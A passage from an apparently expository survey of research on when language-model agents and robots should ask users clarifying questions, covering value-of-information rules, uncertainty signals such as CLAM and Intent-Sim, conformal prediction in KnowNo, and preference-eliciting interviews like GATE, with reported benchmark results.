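The model also has to estimate how good each result would be and how likely each intent is, and errors in those estimates can make a question look more valuable than it is. Dong and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they raised the penalty per question in the guessing games, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. At a penalty of 0.05, their method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't lose by asking,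 on average, because it asks only when it expects a net gain. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and a wrong diagnosis is the more serious mistake.

When Zhang and colleagues later adapted the method for their customer-service tasks, it did worse. The agents' task score fell from 49.4 to 47.4, and the burden on users, measured as attention cost, rose slightly from 29.5 to 30.7. Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the attention cost to 13.7 but also lowered the task score to 44.7. These results don't quite test the original rule, because the adapted version compared the cost of a question with its information gain rather than with the expected improvement in the result.

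REVOIR and the method from Dong and colleagues both look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the manager's agent doesn't know which type of quarter to use or who the readers are, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right report still saves 10 minutes, and any other loses 20. Without any answers, the agent should write nothing. One answer would raise its chance of being right to 50%, but writing a report would still lose 5 minutes on average, so it should still write nothing. Each question is therefore worth nothing by itself, and an agent that looks only one question ahead will give up, even though the two answers together are worth 10 minutes.

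Pranav M R and colleagues note that a question can be worth asking because it makes later questions useful, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR does not account for this. But looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, an agent has to simulate 10 outcomes to look one question ahead, 100 for two, and 1,000 for three.

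## How can a model tell that it does not know what the user wants?

The rule for when to ask depends on how likely each reading of the request is. In the earlier examples, the agent gave the fiscal-quarters reading a probability of 0.7, but a language model doesn't come with a list of readings and their probabilities. Developers have to estimate them from the model, usually in one of four ways.

### Four signals

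Developers can ask the model whether the request is ambiguous and use its yes or no answer. They can also ask it to state its confidence as a number. Both methods work with any model and need little extra computation. But the stated confidence is generated text, so a model that states 0.7 need not be right 70% of the time.

A model calculates token probabilities as it produces text, and these can show its doubt. If it is about to write "fiscal" with a probability of 70% and "calendar" with 30%, it is unsure which is right. The probabilities are usually harder to interpret than this, because the model also divides probability between different wordings of the same thing. Matsnev points out that many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities.

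The remaining option is to run the same request several times and compare the results. Each draft of the quarterly report may look sure of itself, but if seven out of ten use fiscal quarters and three use calendar quarters, the model hasn't settled on a reading. The comparison has to be by meaning, since "fiscal Q3" and "the third quarter of the financial year" are the same answer. Researchers usually measure the spread with entropy:

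H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of drafts in each group. A seven-to-three split gives 0.88 bits, and ten identical drafts give 0. Ten drafts also take ten times the computation of one, which adds up for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

Some developers train a separate classifier instead. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), a classifier checks each request before the coding assistant writes any code. If the classifier flags the request as unclear, a second model writes a clarifying question. Training the classifier requires labelled examples of clear and unclear requests.

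### CLAM: asking the model whether a question is ambiguous

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, combined a direct question with token probabilities. Their method has four steps:

1. Show the model a few questions labelled as ambiguous or not, then the user's question, followed by "This question is ambiguous:".
2. Read the probability that the next token is "True".
3. If it is low, answer the question. If it is high, prompt the model to write a clarifying question.
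4. Give the model the original question, the clarifying question and the user's reply, and have it answer.

The test used 200 pairs of trivia questions. Each pair had a complete question, such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?", and a version that was missing a detail ("Where in England was she born?"). A simulated user who had the complete version answered the model's clarifying questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the model had asked about a question that was already clear. The table shows the scores for a version of GPT-3 as percentages of the maximum.

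| Method | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Tell the model to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always ask | 53.5 | 48.3 |
| CLAM | 54.8 | 54.4 |

CLAM's lead over always asking comes almost entirely from avoiding needless questions. The scores imply that CLAM had asked for clarification on 7 of the clear questions it answered correctly, and the always-ask method on 105 of those it answered correctly. The same model could pick out ambiguous questions when a prompt made it classify them, yet it rarely asked for clarification when told that it should (second row).

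A "she" with no name before it is obviously unclear. The phrase "the quarterly report" looks complete even when it could refer to more than one report, so a classifier that judges the wording could easily miss the ambiguity. CLAM also doesn't check whether the possible readings lead to different results.

### Clarify When Necessary: simulating the user's reply

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) estimates a model's uncertainty about what the user wants with a method called Intent-Sim. The model writes a clarifying question and then generates ten replies that a user might give. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups the replies that mean the same thing. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the distribution of replies across these groups.

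For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. In the paper's example, 80% of the simulated users meant awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. For "There, on the trunk", which the model had to translate into French, 60% meant the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. The model would therefore prioritize asking a question about the translation.

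Zhang and Choi tested this on question answering, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They let each method ask about a fixed share of the examples and measured how much the results improved. The averages below cover all six combinations of task and model. AUROC is the chance that a method scores an example that clarification would improve higher than one it wouldn't. Random guessing would give 0.5.

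| Signal | AUROC | Share of the possible gain from asking about 10% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 10% |
| Asking the model if a follow-up is needed | 0.48 | 7% |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.52 | 7% |
| Disagreement between sampled answers | 0.54 | 13% |
| Intent-Sim | 0.55 | 14% |

Intent-Sim had the highest AUROC in four of the six combinations, and in the best case its questions achieved 24% of the possible gain. But on average it was only slightly better than chance and barely ahead of comparing the answers themselves. The models were GPT-3 and two small versions of Llama 2, so current models may do better. Another limitation is that many requests get the same score, because ten samples can split in only a few ways.

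### Hard problems look like unclear requests

Zhang and Choi simulated replies because disagreement between answers can come from doubt about facts as well as doubt about intent. Ten drafts of the quarterly report may give different revenue totals because the model is uncertain which quarters the manager means, or because it makes mistakes adding up the ledger. The entropy of the answers could be the same in both cases, but only the first calls for a question. The model's confidence can also be too high. If it has assumed fiscal quarters without asking, it may be quite confident that its fiscal report is correct.

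The two causes are often mixed up in programming. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, writes several programs for the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks a question if their outputs differ. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) retested it with four recent models in *CONTRA* and found that only 17% of its questions asked for a missing detail that no earlier question had covered. Some of the programs produced different outputs only because they contained mistakes.

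Their own method, CONTRA, begins with a candidate question, such as whether a sales total should include returned orders. It writes two plausible answers and generates three programs for each, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the agreed outputs for the two answers differ on at least one input. This prevents questions caused by a single faulty program or by a detail that doesn't affect the outputs.

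Using six programs per question takes a lot of computation. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri and colleagues, avoids this for agents that fill in forms or call other software. The agent tracks which fields the user has left open, such as a date or a destination, separately from its doubt about its own predictions.

### Two scores in place of one

Matsnev uses only a prompt to separate doubt about the request from doubt about the next action. At every step, the agent first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct interpretation) through 0.5 (the user probably has a preference they didn't state) to 1 (critical details are missing). It then chooses an action and states how confident it is that the action will help. If the first score is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask the user a question. Both scores and the reasons for them stay in its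 history.

The tests used a simulated online shop, WebShop, and a simulated household, ALFWorld. Half the requests had details removed. For example, a shopping request might leave out the colour, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. Matsnev compared the method with two agents that stated a single confidence score, one of which could see its earlier scores. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five models. F1 combines the share of incomplete requests an agent asked about with the share of its questions that were needed. The last row was calculated rather than measured.

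| Agent | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the scores clearly helped, but the detector was still weak. Asking every time would have earned a higher F1 score in the shop and about the same score in the household. In the shop, the agents with separate scores classified 49% of requests correctly on average, when a coin toss would get 50%. The comparison doesn't show that asking every time is a good policy, because F1 is a lenient measure for an agent that does so.

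GPT-OSS-120B asked clarifying questions on about 26% of the incomplete shopping requests and, judging from the published rates, on more than 80% of the complete ones. This may be because a request for a particular colour and size is harder to satisfy than a vague one. If so, the model was still treating difficult requests as unclear, even though difficulty and clarity had separate scores.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from having two scores. The new prompt included instructions to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, and it required agents to ask above the threshold. The other agents only had a general instruction to ask if the goal was ambiguous. A fairer comparison would have given all three agents the same encouragement to ask.

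The extra instructions also lowered the average share of tasks completed across Matsnev's five benchmarks, from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev read through tasks that only the two-score agent had failed and found that the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next.

### Ask or Assume: a second agent that looks for gaps

If one agent has trouble doing the work and checking the request at the same time, a developer can split the jobs between two agents. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) does this for programming. A Main Agent explores and edits the code, while an Intent Agent reads the record so far and decides whether information is missing. If it is, the system asks the user.

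They tested it on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. For comparison, a single agent had instructions to check for missing information at every turn and to ask if it found any. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model:

| Setup | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete description, no questions | 54.8% |
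| Incomplete description, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete description, two agents | 69.4% |
| Full description | 70.8% |

The missing information cost the agent 16 percentage points. Asking recovered 6.4 of them with one agent and 14.6 with two.

The single agent's main problem seems to have been noticing the gaps. *Ask or Assume?* also includes an agent that was told the description was incomplete and was required to ask before starting. It solved 70.4%, so the model could ask useful questions and use the replies once it knew something was missing.

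A separate Intent Agent may notice more because that is its only task. Matsnev also suggests that agents overrate their own actions partly because they have to defend an approach they have already chosen, and the Intent Agent hasn't chosen one. Asking earlier may also help. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary for programmers, the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages. Some of the gain might also come simply from the extra computation that a second agent uses.

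The pair was fairly good at not asking questions when it didn't need to. It asked none on 156 of the 500 problems and solved 77% of those, almost exactly the same share as the agent that never asked questions. On the other 344, it solved 66%, compared with about 44% for the agent that never asked. All the descriptions were incomplete, however, so we can't tell from these figures how often the pair would interrupt a user whose description was complete.

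The restraint also depended on the model. With Kimi K2.6, the pair again solved 69.4% of problems, but it asked questions on 87% of problems and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 for Claude on the problems where it asked.

### Unfamiliar tasks and readings nobody thinks of

Fang and colleagues later tried the two-agent design on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of short programming tasks, each with a list of the questions that need to be asked. They allowed five questions per task and averaged the results over four models. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were on the list and not already covered, and recall is the share of the listed questions that the agent asked.

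| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model ask or write code | 42% | 19% |
| Ask or Assume | 33% | 24% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

One design recovered nearly all the lost performance on real software problems but missed about three-quarters of the questions here. The two results aren't directly comparable, since an agent can solve a problem without asking everything on a list. But they are a good reason not to assume that a detector will work as well on a new kind of task.

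Thresholds also transfer poorly between models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household tasks, F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07 for GPT-5.1 but rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for DeepSeek-v3.2. The same stated number evidently means different things in different models. Developers can use labelled examples from the task to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set rate, but the guarantee may not hold once the requests change.

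Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that a model's skill at holding back when it should was largely independent of its skill at the tasks. They gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should act on one and refuse or ask on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Only some of the pairs involved unclear requests, though, while others involved problems such as broken tools or conflicting evidence.

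All these signals can miss a misunderstanding, because they measure doubt only between readings that the model considers. If all ten drafts use fiscal quarters, the entropy is zero, even if the manager wanted calendar quarters. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of programming benchmarks, found two tasks whose instructions had two coherent readings. Every attempt the auditors examined took a different reading from the official solution. More samples from those models would probably have repeated the same assumption.

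Some kinds of missing detail are especially easy to overlook. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026) reports that the top models caught every gap about numerical precision, but most models caught none about the order in which things should happen. To find a wider range of missing details, CONTRA has the model generate questions in repeated rounds and hides its earlier questions in some of those rounds. After about four rounds, the candidates included most of the questions on the benchmark's list, along with many useless ones. Filtering out the useless ones also removed good ones, leaving about half of the listed questions before the five-question limit was applied.

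## Can a robot that asks for help guarantee a success rate?

A system that asks when it is unsure needs a threshold for "unsure", which developers have so far mostly chosen by trial and error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates the threshold from labelled examples, so that mistakes stay below a rate the developer chooses. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a robot planner that asks a person for help whenever it can't narrow its options down to one.

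### Calculating the threshold

Suppose a kitchen robot uses a language model to choose between possible actions. The model gives each action a confidence between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how far to trust those numbers. The developer collects 19 example requests, finds out what each person wanted, and calculates a nonconformity score for each example:

nonconformity score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct action

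A high score means that the model gave the correct action little confidence. If the developer accepts an error rate of 0.2, the rest takes three steps:

1. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest.
2. Take the score in position (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 16, rounding the position up if necessary. Suppose this score is 0.7.
3. For each new request, keep every action that the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

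The actions that remain form the prediction set. If it contains one action, the robot goes ahead, and otherwise it asks. These two requests, with made-up confidences, show the difference:

| Request | Confidence in each action | Prediction set | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the Coke" | Coke 0.86, Pepsi 0.09, something else 0.05 | Coke | Brings the Coke |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | Plastic bowl 0.52, metal bowl 0.41, something else 0.07 | Plastic bowl, metal bowl | Asks which bowl |

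The method guarantees that the set for a new request will contain the correct action at least 80% of the time, as long as the request comes from the same source as the examples. If we sort the new request's score together with the other 19, it is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions. If it lands in one of the first 16, it is no higher than the threshold, so the correct action stays in the set. The chance of that is 16/20, or 80%.

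This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. If the model often gives the correct action a confidence of only 0.05, many of the calibration scores will be 0.95, and the threshold will let almost every action into the sets. The sets will still contain the correct action 80% of the time, but the robot will ask about nearly every request.

The number of examples matters in two ways. With 19, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% would require the 20th-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the method would have to keep every option. The 80% is also an average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. About 5% of 19-example sets would produce a threshold whose true success rate is 64% or less. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and aimed above their target. By their formula, aiming for about 89% makes it 99% certain that the true rate is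 at least 85%.

### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

KnowNo turns each decision into a multiple-choice test:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene, the request and a few worked examples, and writes four different actions the robot could take. The program adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the list.
2. The model has to name the correct option with a single letter. The program reads the probability of each letter from A to E and uses it as the confidence.
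3. The program keeps the options above the calibrated threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set, or stops the robot if the correct action isn't there. Someone who chooses "an option not listed here" tells the robot what to do instead.

Scoring single letters works better than scoring whole sentences because the probability of a sentence depends on its length and wording. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences on requests with vague quantities, the average set grew from 2.2 to 4.1 options, and the robot asked for help every time instead of 79% of the time.

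If people always answer correctly and the robot can carry out any action it chooses, it fails only when the correct action is missing from the set, so the guaranteed rate at which sets include the correct action is also a guaranteed rate of task success. If the model's confidences are accurate, the method also produces the smallest possible sets on average, but that doesn't always mean the fewest questions. Sets of 1, 1 and 4 options have the same average size as three sets of 2, but they lead to one question instead of three.

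### Plans with several steps

A robot that sorts three items has to make three correct choices. If each set independently contained the correct action 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the sorting argument fails for individual steps.

Ren and colleagues instead treat the whole plan as one example and score it by its least confident step. If the model gave the three correct actions confidences of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.8, the plan's confidence is 0.35 and its nonconformity score is 0.65. They calibrate on these scores and use the resulting threshold at every step. If the correct action with the lowest confidence passes, the others pass too, so the guarantee covers the entire plan. However, the hardest step in each plan determines the threshold, which can cause extra questions at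 easier steps.

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested what happens without this precaution, using software agents that follow directions through scanned buildings. They first calibrated on individual steps, with an allowed error of 30%. Two of the four navigation models were so confident at most steps that the threshold fell almost to zero. Their sets shrank to the top-ranked direction alone, so those agents would never have asked for help. When the researchers instead calibrated on one score per route, taken from its worst step, the share of routes with the correct direction in every set came within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

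### Blocks, toy food and a kitchen

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls around a table. They made the requests vague in one of three ways: an odd name for an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), an unclear number ("a few blocks") or an unclear position ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closer overall than any other method. It asked for help with 18% of the requests with odd names, 79% of those with unclear numbers and 69% of those with unclear positions.

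The main comparison was with Simple Set, which uses the same confidences as KnowNo but doesn't calibrate them. It adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. In the simulation, Simple Set missed its targets and needed more help than KnowNo to reach the same success rate, as much as 24% more when positions were unclear.

Next, a real robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to what a simulated person liked. The person preferred healthy food, but the model saw only some of the person's likes and dislikes. Each trial had three items, and the target success rate was 75%. In a third test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. The target there was 85%. For both tests, the researchers adjusted Simple Set so that its plans would succeed as often as KnowNo's.

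| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps where the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Calibration reduced the number of questions in both tasks, and asking for help greatly improved the plans. But the sorting robot still asked at least one question in 92% of its trials, compared with 100% for Simple Set. Its plans failed in 24% of trials. Since it asked no questions in only 8% of trials, at least two-thirds of the failures happened in trials where it had asked for help. In those trials, the set left out the correct action at some step.

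If the person always answers correctly, a robot that asked an open question about every item should have made no planning mistakes. KnowNo asked less often, at 58% of steps instead of 100%, but got about a quarter of its plans wrong.

### What an average leaves out

The guaranteed success rate is an average over requests like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't ensure that rate for any particular request or user. In one kitchen trial, the robot was asked to put the soda in the drawer when there were two drawers. KnowNo's set of possible actions included only the top one. The person meant the top drawer, so this counted as a success, but someone who meant the middle drawer would have got the wrong result without being asked. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The guarantee allows such mistakes if they are rare enough overall.

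A single error rate also counts all mistakes equally, so bringing the wrong soda is as bad as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The value-of-information rule would make the robot more willing to ask about the bowl than about the soda.

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on household requests, some involving safety hazards, with a target of 85%. Although its sets contained the intended action 84.5% of the time overall, KnowNo asked for help on about half of the requests that were already clear. When it acted without asking, it was wrong about a third of the time.

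Their own method, introspective planning, has the model reason about a request before it scores the options. The researchers first collect 400 requests with their correct options, and the model writes an explanation of why they are correct. When a new request arrives, the program finds the three most similar ones and shows the model their explanations. The developer can then apply conformal prediction or just let the model list the options it considers valid.

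| Method | Set contains the intended action | Asked about clear requests | Wrong when it acted without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal prediction | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, model lists the options | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The version without a guarantee got the best results, with a measured success rate of 96.5%. The other version's 85% guarantee holds only if future requests are like past ones, so it doesn't protect developers if requests change. If requests stay similar, a good score on a few hundred test requests is already strong evidence of how well the robot will do. The practical advantage of conformal prediction is that developers can choose the success rate in advance and see how many questions it takes.

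### When conditions change after calibration

Feliren and colleagues calibrated their agents in one group of buildings and tested them in others. The agents' sets of possible directions included the correct one often enough to meet the target for individual steps, but not for complete routes. A home robot could have the same problem if its developers calibrate it in one kitchen and customers use it in others.

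A change in the model's settings can matter as much as a change in its surroundings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification tasks. They varied the temperature and the quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory). On one difficult benchmark with a target of 90%, the sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. With different settings but the same models and questions, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case. An engineer who compresses a robot's model to fit a cheaper chip could break the guarantee without noticing.

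One remedy is to calibrate separately for each combination of settings and use the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this restores the guarantee for every combination included. The cautious threshold produces larger prediction sets, so a robot would ask more questions.

A planner can still meet its target success rate when test conditions differ from those used for calibration. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) calibrated a planner on a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. On the second grid, 98.1% of its plans were correct, against a target of 95%. Both grids used the same four types of task, so the change was fairly mild.

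### Errors in seeing, moving and answering

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text description of the scene is accurate and that the robot can carry out its plans. In the kitchen test, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because its movements worked about 86% of the time.

*LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) addresses the first assumption by multiplying the model's confidence in each action by a feasibility score. One version of the score is zero if the action involves an object that the robot hasn't detected. This rules out "pick up the coffee cup" when the user mentions a cup that isn't on the counter. In a second version, a language model judges whether the action is possible and safe. A third uses the object detector's own probabilities, so that doubt about what the robot sees affects the choice.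 In real-world tests, the method needed over 33% less help than earlier ones at a success rate of 70%. Mullen and Manocha compared many thresholds instead of calibrating one, so the results are evidence that the scores are better but don't guarantee a success rate.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) calibrates the planner and the movements together to account for movements that fail. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, then chooses from the descriptions plus "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the user to take the controls and correct its movement, and it later trains on the correction.

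The method was tested on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins. In 20 trials with vague requests, an uncalibrated version chose a wrong movement 40% of the time and succeeded 50% of the time. The calibrated version chose wrongly 10% of the time and succeeded 65% of the time. In the remaining 25%, it correctly detected that it needed help. Training on the corrections raised the success rate to 80%, but it also raised the rate of wrong movements to 20%.

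Yuan and colleagues also calibrate their sets to contain every suitable option, whereas KnowNo's sets need to contain only one. When asked for something to drink, KnowNo kept only the bottled tea and left out two other drinks. That is fine for someone who will drink anything, but it is a guess if the person has an unstated preference. Including every suitable option makes the robot more likely to ask. Yuan and colleagues' guarantee still assumes that the predicted results and the descriptions are correct.

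None of these methods allows for a person who gives a wrong answer. If a robot asks about every request, its sets contain the correct action 85% of the time, and the person then chooses correctly 80% of the time, it will succeed only 68% of the time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes this risk in its tests of robots that ask why an attempt failed. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration, which would require data on how often people answer incorrectly.

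### Weak models ask more questions

When Ren and colleagues replaced KnowNo's usual model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, the kitchen plans still met the 85% target, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E regardless of what those options contained, and the calibrated threshold compensated by letting more options through.

Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case. A small model, Gemma3-1B, was so often confident and wrong that its sets had to include all six possible actions to reach 95%, so it asked for help at every step. After ordinary training on correct plans, it asked at 12.7% of steps. The researchers then recalculated the threshold during training and penalised the model when the set contained both the correct action and a wrong one. This reduced questions to 9.7% of steps and raised the share of tasks completed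 without questions from 41% to 50%.

The requests in that experiment were clear, such as "pick up the yellow ball". The model's uncertainty was about how to move, not what the user wanted, and conformal prediction can't distinguish the two. Users may be much less willing to tell a robot to turn left than to say which bowl they meant.

Robots can also ask fewer questions by replanning first. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), a robot with several options left has its team plan the step again in a different order. It asks a person only if that doesn't narrow the options to one. Replanning takes more computation and may be impractical for large teams.

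*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) instead sets one limit on errors and another on how often the robot asks for help. It uses calibration data to look for settings that satisfy both. A weak model may have no such settings, and the developer then has to accept more mistakes or more questions, or find a better model.

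## Can a language model interview people about their preferences?

KnowNo asks about one action at a time. A system that will make many choices for the same person, such as picking articles for her to read, could instead interview her once. Li and colleagues call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model asks the questions, the person answers in her own words, and the model uses the transcript to predict her later choices.

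### Trading effort for accuracy

A good interview takes little effort and leads to accurate predictions. Li and colleagues combine the two aims in one quantity, which a system should make as small as possible on average across its users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂ₛ)

Here s is everything the person has told the system, and C(s) is the effort this took, measured for example in words typed. A is the average difference between the person's choices (f) and the choices the model predicts from s (f̂ₛ). The paper calls A "alignment", but it is zero when every prediction is right, so lower is better. The weights α and β set how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth.

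Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of a user's choices after she spends one minute writing a prompt, and about 20% after a five-minute interview. If a minute of her effort counts as much as one percentage point of error, the totals are 31 for the prompt and 25 for the interview, so the interview is better. If a minute counts as much as three points, the totals are 33 and 35, so the prompt is better.

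GATE differs from three older ways of telling a model what someone wants:

| | The person labels examples | The person uses her own words |
|---|---|---|
| **No follow-up** | Supervised learning | Written prompt |
| **The system chooses what to ask next** | Active learning | GATE |

In supervised learning, a person might mark 30 articles as interesting or not. In active learning, the program picks which article she should mark next. Either way, a "yes" to an article about tennis doesn't reveal whether she follows the professionals or wants to improve her serve. She could explain this in a written prompt, but only if she thought of it, whereas a language model interviewing her can ask.

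### Three kinds of question

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as the interviewer. These examples of its three kinds of question are shortened from their transcripts:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Would you read an article called "The Intersection of Yoga and Mental Health"? |
| Yes-or-no question | Is it ethical to steal a loaf of bread to feed a starving child? |
| Open question | Which special characters should an email address allow, and where? |

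GPT-4 followed a prompt to write the most informative question it could on a point it hadn't yet covered, without calculating which question would be most useful.

People could always say more than the question required. The model asked one participant about an invented case in which someone steals bread from a large corporation to feed their family. The participant replied that this would probably be fine, but that stealing to get back at the corporation would not. A plain "yes" wouldn't have shown that the thief's motive mattered.

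### What happened with 388 people

The researchers preregistered their experiment, publishing the plan in advance. They recruited 388 people in groups of 19 to 31, and each group used one method on one of three subjects: which articles the person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Participants spent up to five minutes answering questions or writing a prompt. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers.

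The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it predicted "yes" with a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. A second measure tracked this score's improvement minute by minute, so useful information counted more if it came early.

Interviews improved predictions on all three subjects compared with knowing nothing about the person, although for emails only the invented cases made a statistically significant difference. GATE methods did better than written prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score and 7 of 10 on the time-weighted score. The paper reports these counts, but three kinds of question and three subjects make only nine comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts on every subject, though the groups were too small to rule out chance for the bread question.

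For articles, the interviews also did significantly better than both labelling methods, and open questions did best. The active-learning method was a fairly weak comparison, because it sorted news articles into 15 groups and took one from each group in turn, regardless of the person's answers. But in trials with simulated people, two other ways of picking articles did about as well.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how mentally demanding their method was. They found the interviews no harder than writing a prompt, and generally easier when they only had to judge cases or answer yes-or-no questions. A separate comparison gave no sign that the interviews had changed people's judgements.

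### When an interview beats a written prompt

People are not very good at writing down their own preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted "user@domain.edu". A model that followed the written rule would have wrongly rejected that address. On average, GPT-4's predictions about emails were slightly worse with participants' written prompts than with no information, though the difference may be noise.

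People also overestimate how much they have covered. Those who wrote prompts about articles rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 at first, but 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. An interviewer can raise some of the missing cases while people can still answer. Participants reported more cases they hadn't thought of with bread and emails than with articles, probably because those subjects have trickier exceptions.

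An interview can't help much if nearly everybody wants the same thing, because the model can already guess the answer. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much participants disagreed. Disagreement averaged 0.77 bits per test question, roughly what a 77–23 split would give, so there was something to learn. But participants hardly differed on many of the questions, and an interview about those would have been wasted effort.

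It is also unclear how much the interviewer needs to adapt to the answers. Li and colleagues had no group that answered a fixed list of questions. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in interviews with homeowners about windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 people follow-up questions and gave another 154 a fixed list. The follow-ups produced longer and broader answers, but a model predicting each person's reactions to real advertisements did no better with the adaptive interviews than with the fixed ones. Predictions from either kind of interview were better than those based only on age, income and similar facts. A well-written questionnaire may therefore be enough for a system that needs to predict choices.

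The subject of the interview probably matters more. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 scored 40.0% at predicting their choices with the full transcript and 39.2% without any information about the person. Picking the most popular answer scored 40.7%. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the others.

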